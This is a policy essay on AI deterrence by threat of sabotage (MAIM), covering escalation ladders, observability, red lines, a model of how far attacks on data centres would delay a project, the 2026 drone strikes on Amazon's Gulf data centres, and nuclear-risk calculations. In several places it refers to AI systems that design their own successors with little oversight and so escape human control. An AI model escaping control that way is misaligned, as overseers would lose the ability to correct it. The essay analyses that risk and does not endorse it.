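*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument six months later in response to critics. If only one state had superhuman AI scientists and engineers, it could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to use this power peacefully, which is the usual commitment problem. Russia, for example, would not trust American assurances.

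*Superintelligence Strategy* adds a danger that does not depend on the builder's intentions. AI systems that design their own successors with little human oversight may escape everyone's control. A rival would therefore be in danger whether the project succeeded or failed, and so would the builder's allies. The bargaining models of preventive war leave out this danger. Even a binding promise to share the gains would not reassure a rival that expects the builder to lose control of the AI.

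The argument also depends on the leader getting far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubted that this would happen, because China was then only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lag could become a huge gap in ability once a project reached an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that no longer needs people, which is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. They quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to show that leading companies are planning for it, and conclude that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

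Leaders would still have to understand all this in time. The critics doubted that they would, but Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and cyber forces routinely prepare to disrupt it. That is a good reason to expect spying and contingency plans, but not much evidence that a head of government would order an attack. For example, American officials studied attacks on China's nuclear programme in some detail before President Johnson's advisers decided against one.

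### Why AI projects look easy to disable

Hendrycks and Khoja think a capable state could cripple any leading AI project today. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories guard their secrets poorly against a determined state. The best chips come through a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. A project could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money away from its effort to stay ahead.

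If that is right, the threat of sabotage slows a project even when nobody attacks, because a builder who fears an attack has to pay for guards, backups and spare sites. A coalition of rich states could afford these more easily than a company. Wildeford and Delaney also expect projects to become less vulnerable, since builders could rebuild after an attack, move training elsewhere or divide it among many sites.

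### The escalation ladder and the measures to steady it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from small, covert acts to large, open ones. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis identifies the main rungs as covert sabotage, open cyberattack, physical attack and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The builder gets a chance to back down at each step. The attacker, who cannot be sure that milder methods will work, can find out before trying harsher ones.

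Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a longer list that includes assassinations and ends with nuclear weapons, though he thinks the most severe steps are far less likely than the mildest. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors suggests that stealing a trained model is also a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the rivals. It would be an unusual one, since theft leaves the victim's project undamaged.

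An escalation ladder is dangerous if the two sides understand it differently, so the proposal includes measures to make it more stable. Governments would tell each other which projects alarm them and how they might respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They would also open data centres to verification, such as checks on chip locations or AI-assisted inspections, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

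Some of these measures require a government to stay vulnerable on purpose. Delaney points out that a supporter of MAIM should therefore not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. This is awkward because *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A laboratory could in principle keep out terrorists while remaining open to a superpower's spies, but that standard would be strange and hard to meet.

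### A forecast and a recommendation

The paper forecasts that states will sabotage threatening projects and recommends that they organize the threat of sabotage so that it keeps the peace. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt likewise expect MAIM to become "the default regime" and then explain what the United States must do for it to work. Wildeford and Delaney could not tell which claim the paper was making, and the apparent author who commented on their article conceded that the paper could have been clearer. In that comment, the forecast is that states can already watch and cripple each other's AI projects and have reason to do so, and the recommendation is that they should preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes.

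Either claim could be true without the other. There might be a good case for organizing a threat of sabotage even if states would otherwise do nothing while a rival lost control of its AI. And if states are already inclined to sabotage each other, announcing it could still make matters worse, because leaders find it harder to back away from a public threat than from a covert operation.

Delaney has put rough numbers on the forecast, with the United States as the builder and China as the attacker. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance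 that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months.

But his second step already includes that delay, so his figures imply a 42% chance of delay (0.7 × 0.6). The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. In the remaining 17%, China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome that deterrence should prevent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how someone can be fairly confident of sabotage and much less confident of peace.

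Yudkowsky made a similar recommendation in 2023, according to MIRI's essay. He called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. In his plan, states would first reach an agreement and then use force to uphold it. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with the threat of sabotage, because they think it would give wary rivals the strong reason they need to accept limits or inspections.

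### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, a state may own as many missiles as it likes, and its rival threatens to retaliate only if the state uses them. Under MAIM, the rival threatens to stop the state from finishing the weapon. MIRI's essay describes this difference with the standard terms deterrence by punishment, which threatens to leave an aggressor worse off even if its plan succeeds, and deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the plan fail. The lower rungs of the MAIM ladder are denial, but attacks on non-AI targets are punishment.

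Hendrycks and Khoja call the threat they describe "preemption" and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The usual term would be "preventive attack".

*Superintelligence Strategy* has to rely on denial because it expects punishment to come too late. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show why. Suppose that a nuclear power is considering a first strike. V is what it would gain by disarming its rival, and π is the probability that the strike destroys the rival's whole arsenal. D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of the strike itself. Striking is better than waiting only if

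V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike that is 90% likely to succeed makes sense for any prize above about 12. If it is only 10% likely to succeed, the prize must exceed 910. A second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate, pushes π towards zero and the required prize towards infinity, so both sides can safely wait.

In the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting is unsafe because the winner dominates the loser completely and the loser cannot retaliate. An excluded state that believed this would have to act before the project succeeded. But the belief may be wrong. Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable.

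Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that make MAD work and ask whether MAIM shares them.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Does MAIM have it, according to Wildeford and Delaney? |
|---|---|
| An unmistakable line (the launch of a missile) | No |
| Warning in time to react | No, because a project may be hidden or hard to judge |
| Certainty about who attacked | No |
| Ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Unclear |
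| Retaliation almost certainly works | Unclear, because sabotage may fail |
| Weapons that are hard to lose control of | Doubtful, because AI may escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja object that several of these are the wrong tests, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They are right about the third and fourth rows, because a state that wants to stop a project does not need to survive an attack by that project first, and it usually knows whose project it is. The other rows are harder to dismiss.

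In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr makes the deeper criticism that MAIM would make first strikes a permanent policy, whereas the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could carry one out successfully. Like Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, he would prefer AI infrastructure that can survive an attack. MAIM's supporters and these critics therefore disagree about whether vulnerable AI projects make war more or less likely.

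### What outsiders can see

A state that relies on threats of sabotage can attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks both mistakes are likely. Outsiders can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which do not show up in satellite photographs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might wrongly think it was racing to superintelligence.

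Solving this with more spying would be difficult and risky. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites. A spy who can monitor a project can usually steal from it too, so the victim may treat monitoring as a hostile act. Arnold adds that a leading state would have good reason to spread false information about its progress.

MIRI's essay points out that even developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model's abilities can keep growing after its initial training. Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line if it needs inspections to know whether the rival has crossed it. To get the inspections, it would have to threaten something it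 can already see, such as ordinary data centres, and states tend to resist such blackmail.

The gap between the laboratories' internal and public models has probably made the problem worse since then. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who know about the companies' internal debates, including whether to keep future frontier models in-house. Foreign governments can learn a good deal about American AI by using American products, but they would lose this source of information if the best models were never sold. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a company is withholding a model because it is unsafe or because it wants to hide a breakthrough.

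Still, if two dozen people will talk to a journalist, a competent intelligence service can probably find out at least as much. It can learn from such sources that the models are strong, but learning how close they are to doing research without people is much harder.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposed verification would improve visibility. The first point is correct, because states have a motive to attack on bad information even without a written doctrine. But MAIM could add to the danger. In an earlier commentary that Mazarr quotes, he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller expected each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and warned that the result could be a hair-trigger balance.

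The second point depends on inspections that do not exist yet. The record in Iran is discouraging, since inspectors had less access after sabotage and strikes there. The observability objection therefore holds as long as states have to rely on spies. It would be much weaker if they agreed on inspections before the first serious attack.

### Where to draw the line

Progress towards superintelligence comes in small steps, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. A builder can take each step without giving its rival a clear reason to attack, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing. Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China would consider grounds for an attack.

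Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line, which is a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour also work without a precise definition. Delaney adds that nobody has told Russia exactly what one of its jets must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired.

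These examples show that a vague threat can deter a definite act, such as taking down a power grid, which the victim notices at once. But the full automation of AI research may not happen on a particular day. A company can keep a few people nominally in charge and go on calling its research AI-assisted even after those people have stopped making much difference.

MIRI's essay suggests drawing the line earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. States could monitor these much more easily, so the objection is weaker against an earlier line, though it remains serious against the one Hendrycks and Khoja prefer. But with an earlier line, states would have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI and threaten to attack what most governments regard as ordinary industry.

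Mazarr doubts there will be a single moment that could serve as a red line, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, states following MAIM would have no trigger for sabotage, but they would also have less to prevent, since no single step would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

A guardian project might be easier to recognize than a company making gradual progress, because a coalition would probably have to negotiate the guardian's mandate and cost, and some of those negotiations would become public. But a coalition that expected sabotage would have a strong reason to keep its plans secret for as long as possible.

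### How much time a recursion would leave

Abecassis fears that waiting for a recursion leaves the response until the last possible moment. In Hendrycks and Khoja's account of his objection, the recursion could take only days or weeks. They answer that in most projections it would take months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. If those projections proved too optimistic, they say, inspections would let states enforce an earlier line with a wider margin of safety.

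Even if a recursion takes months, a rival could run short of time to climb the escalation ladder. Suppose the recursion takes three months, like the final stage in the example from Bostrom's book, and the rival needs one of them to detect it and persuade its leaders. That leaves two months for four rungs, or about two weeks on each to attack, assess the damage and wait for the builder to respond. If the recursion took a year, the rival would have nearly three months for each rung. A government with only two weeks per rung would be tempted to skip the lower ones, which make MAIM less dangerous than war.

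Fear of a fast recursion could also provoke an attack before the recursion had begun. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side thinks about attacking first because it expects the other to attack upon suspecting that success is near. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sudden breakthroughs could plausibly cause early or mistaken escalation, but they blame the race rather than their proposal.

Delaney notes that progress could also be too slow for MAIM. China may not have time to react if progress is very fast, but if it is very slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead, and China would then have no reason to attack. He expects something in between, lasting months to years. Nobody knows yet how long a recursion would take. The objection from speed would be close to fatal for MAIM if it took a few weeks, but fairly weak if it took a year or more.

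### Threats against a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with MAIM threats is that the builder may be able to deter the sabotage. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader who ordered such an attack on an American AI project could risk nuclear war, and a missile strike on a data centre would be riskier still. China's leaders might therefore prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence.

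Mazarr argues in the RAND commentary that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Frontier training is still concentrated in fairly few places, so an attacker might interrupt one project by hitting only a handful of them. But it would probably have to hit many more to keep the builder from moving the work to ordinary commercial data centres.

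Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They expect norms to shift as governments grasp the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Norms may well shift, as opinion of the Osirak raid did for a time. But that affects how bystanders judge an attack, while the danger comes from the victim, a nuclear-armed state that might not accept that the attack was self-defence.

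Their best example of a vague threat that works, the American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, also supports the other side. If that threat has deterred attacks on the power grid, it might also deter attacks on a guardian's data centres. The apparent author who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article calls it plausible, though destabilizing, that a state could protect its project by threatening all-out retaliation.

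Covert sabotage is a much more believable threat than open attack, but it may not be enough to stop an AI project. MIRI's essay describes war games in which the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both projects but stopped neither, though Abecassis says he has seen only a limited number of games.

Secrecy also makes bargaining harder. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a builder will worry about sabotage whoever carries it out. That is true of denial, but the escalation ladder is also a way to send messages, and a builder that cannot tell who attacked it does not know whose demands to meet. An attacker can hardly bargain without identifying itself and risking retaliation. The credibility objection therefore still applies to any open attack on a nuclear-armed coalition. It is weaker against covert sabotage, which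 is also less likely to stop the project.

### What each side has to lose

MAIM also works only if a state building the AI would rather stop than be attacked. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that it would. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they say that a state that halts its AI programme loses essentially the same thing it would lose in a successful attack, the programme itself.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this makes denial. Suppose that superintelligence is worth V to the builder, the project costs K, and sabotage stops it with probability s. Racing is then worth (1 − s)V − K on average, and stopping is worth nothing. The threat deters a builder that cares only about the average if

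s > 1 − K/V

If the prize is worth ten times the cost of the project, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time to deter the project. If the prize is worth a hundred times the cost, that rises to more than 99%. If sabotage works only half the time against the larger prize, the attacker has to add a punishment worth more than 49 times the cost of the project. This is why MIRI's essay predicts that an effective version of MAIM would rely on broader punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. Cautious leaders might abandon the project sooner than the formula implies, but those who feared that a rival would get there first might continue regardless.

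Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the builder carries on, because the builder would have to spend money on protection and might choose slower, less risky methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what kind of opponent they faced. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage can slow a project, but a weaker one that MAIM works as deterrence, because it assumes that the attacks have started and the builder is still building.

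Another objection is that the vulnerability is not really mutual. Both sides would lose nearly everything under MAD, but under MAIM each risks only its AI sector, and one sector is usually stronger. Suppose two states are otherwise equal, but AI adds 100 units to the leader's power and 40 to the laggard's. If both lose their AI, the laggard erases its 60-unit disadvantage. A losing state would gladly make that trade, so the threat to its own AI would not deter it.

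Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to answering this when they say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They could fairly argue that the laggard's willingness to trade makes its threat more believable, which helps to deter the leader. But then MAIM cannot stop the laggard from attacking too early or attacking AI that threatens nobody, and only the fear of some other retaliation would.

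Inspections could do much to solve the problems of observation, thresholds and speed, because they would let states enforce an earlier and clearer line. They would help much less with credibility or unequal stakes. An earlier line might make the credibility problem worse, since few leaders would risk nuclear war over a data centre that was years away from producing a superintelligence. MAIM also relies on ordinary military deterrence to stop a losing state from sabotaging whatever it likes, and the same deterrence protects a nuclear-armed coalition's guardian.

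## How long attacks on computing infrastructure would delay a project

Destroying a state's data centres would mostly delay its AI project, because the state could build more, although people who discuss MAIM often treat a sabotaged project as a stopped one. In a quantitative model published in 2026, physical attacks on compute delay a project by roughly one to five years, or by no more than three if they come in the last year before superintelligence.

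### The model and its results

The model applies to the United States and China. It assumes that a project needs a certain amount of effective compute to reach a given level of AI ability. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, so an algorithm that halves the computing needed to reach that level doubles the effective compute of every chip the project owns. The model uses one threshold for AI that outperforms human AI researchers and a higher one for superintelligence. The delay is the extra time a project takes to reach a threshold because of an attack.

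Most of the model's inputs are other people's forecasts and data. The growth of the world's compute comes from Romeo Dean's forecast, and Epoch AI's data helps to show how each country divides its share among data centres. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute. The model's author lowers this to 9% by the time of the attack, expecting the United States to have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access. The effect of compute on software comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, more compute leads to better algorithms, so an attack both removes hardware and slows research.

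The author considers three scales of attack.

| Scale | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either 50–90% of existing compute or the capacity to make new chips | Very little delay from the loss of existing compute. At its best, the loss of production causes nearly ten times as much, but the effect fades as the project matures |
| Medium | Both | Not much more delay at its best, but the effect lasts longer |
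| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | The longest delays |

The range of one to five years covers attacks of very different scales. A single attack on data centres would delay the project by about a year or less. A delay of several years would require attacks on dozens of sites, which the victim could easily mistake for the start of a general war, even if the attacker said its aims were limited.

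### How a project would make up its losses

When a country is adding compute quickly, most of its future compute will come from new chips. As an invented example, suppose that a country has 100 units of compute and expects the total to triple every year. After one year, 200 of its 300 units would come from new chips, so the length of the delay depends heavily on whether an attack destroys existing chips or stops new ones from arriving.

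| Attack | Straight after | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Destroys 90% of existing compute | 10 | 210 | 810 |
| Cuts the supply of new compute by 90% | 100 | 120 | 180 |
| Does both | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Does both and destroys 90% of what still arrives | 10 | 12 | 18 |

In the second row, the country at first has as little compute as it had about two years earlier. But new chips keep arriving on schedule, and they soon outnumber the ones it lost. After a year it is four months behind its original plan, and after two years about five weeks. An attack on production, by contrast, does no harm on the first day but more each year.

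Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Much of the computing infrastructure that a project will use in two years has not been built yet, so an attack today could not destroy it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much compute gives a lead of about one to two years. A country that lost 90% of its compute and never replaced it might therefore fall behind by about that much. This rough outside check is consistent with the model, in which a one-off loss causes a shorter delay because the country replaces the lost compute.

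The second source of recovery is centralization. A government could take most of the surviving chips from other companies and give them to the leading project. In the model, the leading company receives 90% of what is left and uses all of it for AI research. Serving customers would otherwise take up 37% of its compute at first.

A government could offset much of the damage to its leading AI project by giving it most of the compute that survives an attack. Suppose the leading company owns 20 of the country's 100 units of compute and uses 63% of them, or 12.6 units, for research. An attack then destroys 90 of the 100 units. If the government gives the company 90% of the remaining 10, it has 9 units for research, so its research compute falls by less than a third even though the country's total compute falls by 90%.

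If the attacker had damaged only chip production, the country would still have all 100 units, and the same policy would give the company 90, about seven times what it had before the attack. The model's author warns that a limited attack or blockade could backfire by frightening a government into a concentrated national effort.

A government can use this remedy only once. Other companies would lose their research, and businesses would lose the AI services they depend on. The remedy also helps less if the government has already centralized its compute. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, China will probably do so anyway, in clusters of 100,000 or more chips, so that at least one laboratory can nearly match the American ones. A coalition building a guardian might also have pooled its chips from the start, leaving less in reserve.

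Finally, algorithms keep improving. An attack can slow this by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments, but it cannot undo the improvements they have already made. The model's author expects hardware to increase effective compute by at most another thousandfold by 2030, with better algorithms supplying the rest of the growth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that some advances do not depend on large clusters in particular places, so it is hard to see how sabotage would stop them.

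The project may also save its most valuable products, its trained model and research insights, by copying them to another location before an attack. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes this risk in the case of a state that breaks an international agreement on AI and expects others to destroy its compute in response. The state might make the copies just before the attack and so start the race to rebuild with a decisive head start. A coalition could do the same, and copying files is much easier than moving a data centre.

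### What the estimates depend on

The model's most important assumption is that the victim continues its planned construction on schedule after the attack, even though the author expects attacks to frighten private investors and insurers. A government might replace the private money, but it might also be fighting a war or facing an economic crisis. If construction slowed sharply, even a single attack on data centres could cause a long delay.

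Centralization may also be harder than in the model's examples, where it happens in the same month as the attack. A government would have to seize the chips, and engineers would have to make different kinds of hardware in different buildings work together on one project. Some of the chips would probably be unsuitable. These problems would make the delay longer than the model's figures for centralized compute.

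Other assumptions favor the attacker. The model takes the percentage of compute destroyed as given, without addressing whether an attacker could find and hit that much. The 1991 air campaign against Iraq, for example, missed nuclear facilities that the attackers did not know about. A project that expected an attack would probably hide some of its compute.

The conclusion that attacks can only delay superintelligence depends on an intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve so fast that even a damaged project soon has enough effective compute to build it. The model also appears to assume that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. If the best methods work only on very large clusters, losing those clusters would set the project back more.

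If there is no intelligence explosion, attacks could delay a project for longer than the model suggests. But an excluded state also has least to fear in that case, because rivals have time to catch up with a slow project without attacking it. The estimate is therefore most relevant if there is an intelligence explosion, which is also when it is least encouraging for an attacker.

The exact figures are not very reliable because they rest on several forecasts, any of which could be wrong. The ranking of the attacks is more reliable because it follows from simple arithmetic. As long as a country's compute is growing quickly, destroying what it has today matters less than preventing it from getting more. The claim that attacks could only delay a project is weaker, because it depends on the government's willingness to keep rebuilding.

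### The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The one recent case of military attacks on large commercial data centres began early on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Fortune (2026) reported that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates directly, and that another drone landed near an Amazon facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supports the American military. Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

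Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from fighting the fires. It divides its data centres in each region into "availability zones", which back each other up if one has a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the drones took out two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time, so the usual recovery plans failed. Banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery were among the services that went down, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

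After drone strikes damaged its data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, Amazon warned in early March that the physical damage would prolong recovery (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). On 24 March, Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported a second disruption in Bahrain. At the end of April, Amazon said that restoring its operations in the two countries would take several months (Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In early May, the database company MongoDB told customers that their work in Bahrain was not running and that they could not move it elsewhere (MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

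On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its zones in the Emirates, though it was still working on two other sites in the Emirates, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). The damage in Bahrain exceeded what Amazon had designed its backup arrangements to withstand (InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026)). The region had been out of action for most of the time since March, and Amazon promised only an update in the coming months.

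Most customers did not wait that long and restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon kept expanding elsewhere, and a few weeks before the September announcement it unveiled plans for a $6 billion campus in Louisiana. This fits the model, which has permanent local losses alongside rapid overall growth. But we cannot infer from it whether investors would keep paying for new data centres in the United States if somebody had started bombing the existing ones.

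Stopping a frontier project would be different from disrupting a bank's servers. People notice within minutes when a payment system fails, but engineers can pause a model's training and later resume from a saved copy. The data Amazon lost belonged to customers who had kept no copy elsewhere, and a frontier laboratory would be very careless to store the only copy of its best model in one building.

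An AI project would, however, have more trouble than a bank replacing lost hardware. A bank needs relatively few servers and can usually find them in another region. Frontier training needs a large share of a leading company's best chips working together, and there may not be enough spare capacity to replace them. Justin Copie, the chief executive of a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce computing capacity already is. A project would probably recover its files within days but might need many months to replace its chips, unless a government took replacements from someone else.

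### What a delay is worth

In the earlier worked example, an excluded state faced a permanent fall of D = 0.4 in its chance of winning a war. With a discount factor of d = 0.9, that fall cost it 3.6 over all future periods. An attack that postpones the fall by three periods saves it 0.4 in each of those periods. After discounting, the saving is

0.4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 0.98

or 27% of the total loss. The table treats each period as a year. As before, an attack costs 0.5 if the victim does not respond with nuclear weapons and 50 if it does. The last column gives the highest chance of nuclear retaliation at which the attack would still be worthwhile.

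| Length of delay | Value to the attacker | Share of the loss avoided | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.36 | 10% | None, since the attack costs more than it gains |
| 3 years | 0.98 | 27% | 1.0% |
| 5 years | 1.47 | 41% | 2.0% |
| Permanent | 3.6 | 100% | 6.3% |

These limits would be lower still if the coalition offered concessions to avoid an attack. Even so, a government that believed it could end a project for good might accept three times as much nuclear risk as one that expected to delay it by five years (see the last two rows).

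The more patient a government is, the smaller the share of its loss that a temporary delay prevents. If d is 0.99, the permanent loss rises to 39.6, but postponing it by three years reduces it by only about 1.2, or 3%. A government that cares about its country's position a century from now gains little by reaching the same position three years later.

All of this assumes that the delay changes nothing else. An excluded state would hope to use the time to finish its own AI project or to negotiate a share in the guardian. If it has a one-in-four chance of succeeding, so that the shift never happens, a three-year delay is worth about 1.6 instead of 0.98. Even a one-year delay could look very valuable to a rival only a few months behind. But the rival would have to keep its own project intact, and China is less able to strike the United States than the United States is to strike back.

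The attack could also make the eventual shift worse. The model's author argues that delays obtained by force are low-quality, because the attacker has just shown itself to be an imminent threat. A builder that might have used superintelligence generously would have less reason to do so. If the attack made the builder use its advantage more harshly, raising D from 0.4 to 0.5 when the shift came, two-thirds of the benefit of a three-year delay would disappear.

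A state that feared loss of control over the AI would have a similar problem. It might attack to give researchers more time to make the system safe, but the builder might respond by moving the project to a fortified site under military supervision and concentrating on weapons. Three extra years would help only if the builder used them for safety research.

### Early and late attacks

An early attack would cause the longest delay. The project would not yet have most of the compute it needed, so cutting off future supply would do more harm. The attacker would also have fewer sites to hit. By the time AI systems had shown clearly dangerous abilities, the builder would probably have installed most of the chips it needed. In the model, attacks on production lose much of their effect at about that time.

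Governments have usually wanted more evidence before acting, and in Bas and Coe's nuclear cases they attacked more often when the bomb seemed close. They could wait because destroying a reactor before it started running could still set a programme back a long way. An excluded state that waited for similar evidence about a guardian would run the same risk for a shorter delay.

Waiting might still be right. Suppose the state's leaders see a one-in-five chance that the project will ever succeed, and that an attack now would delay it by five years but a later attack by only two. The early attack is worth 1.47 if the danger is real and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.29 on average, and the state would lose 0.5 by attacking even if nobody retaliated. If the leaders wait, they can hold off unless the danger proves real. The two-year delay would then be worth 0.68, which is more than the expected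 loss from attacking as long as the chance of nuclear retaliation is very small.

Waiting makes sense only if a government will still have time to act later, and Forethought warns that if detection takes several days, the intelligence explosion may already be over. A government that believed this might look for an option whose downside was small enough to justify acting early. At these odds, the downside of an early attack would have to be below 0.29, which makes deniable sabotage much more attractive than missiles. But the model covers only physical attacks on compute, and its author says nobody knows how much the milder options would slow a project.

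## Whether a nuclear-armed rival would think it had to strike

A state that bombs a nuclear power's AI project risks nuclear retaliation, so its leaders would probably do it only if they thought waiting was at least as dangerous. Researchers disagree about whether a rival's superintelligence could put a nuclear-armed state at its mercy, and about whether leaders would believe that it could.

### Why a race might provoke an attack

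*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) begins with the argument for racing to build superintelligence, which assumes that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions. They argue that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to provoke an attack, because Chinese and Russian leaders would see an American project the same way American supporters of racing see a Chinese one.

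In their account, superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if it increased military power very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A rival would therefore have no need to attack unless the project's success would stop its nuclear weapons from protecting it, in which case it would have to attack before the project succeeded.

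Katzke and Futerman accept that full-scale American nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker about as much as American superintelligence would. But they think the attacker might expect a limited attack to stay limited, because neither side would want a nuclear war, so cyber and conventional options could make an attack more likely. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House collection, agrees that some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response. He adds that nobody can be certain in advance where that threshold lies, and that crippling American AI by physical attack would take more than a few low-casualty strikes.

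A simple calculation shows how much follows from treating the two disasters as equally bad. Suppose that each costs the excluded state 50, the earlier figure for nuclear retaliation. Let q be the chance that the rival project will end the state's independence if it waits, and r the chance that an attack will bring nuclear retaliation. An attack that stops the project for good, and costs 0.5 if there is no nuclear response, is worthwhile if

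50q > 50r + 0.5(1 − r)

So q has to exceed r by about one percentage point. If r is 10%, leaders would attack once they put the danger of waiting above about 11%. If the attack had only an even chance of removing the danger, that threshold would rise to about 20%. In the earlier example, submission was worth zero, and a state would accept no more than a 6.3% chance of nuclear retaliation even if it was certain to lose by waiting. The case for an attack therefore depends heavily on how bad leaders think submission would be.

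Katzke and Futerman see three ways a race might not provoke an attack. Rivals might not realize how important superintelligence is, but that contradicts the case for racing. The builder might keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or rivals might think they could win the race, but then the builder could not count on winning.

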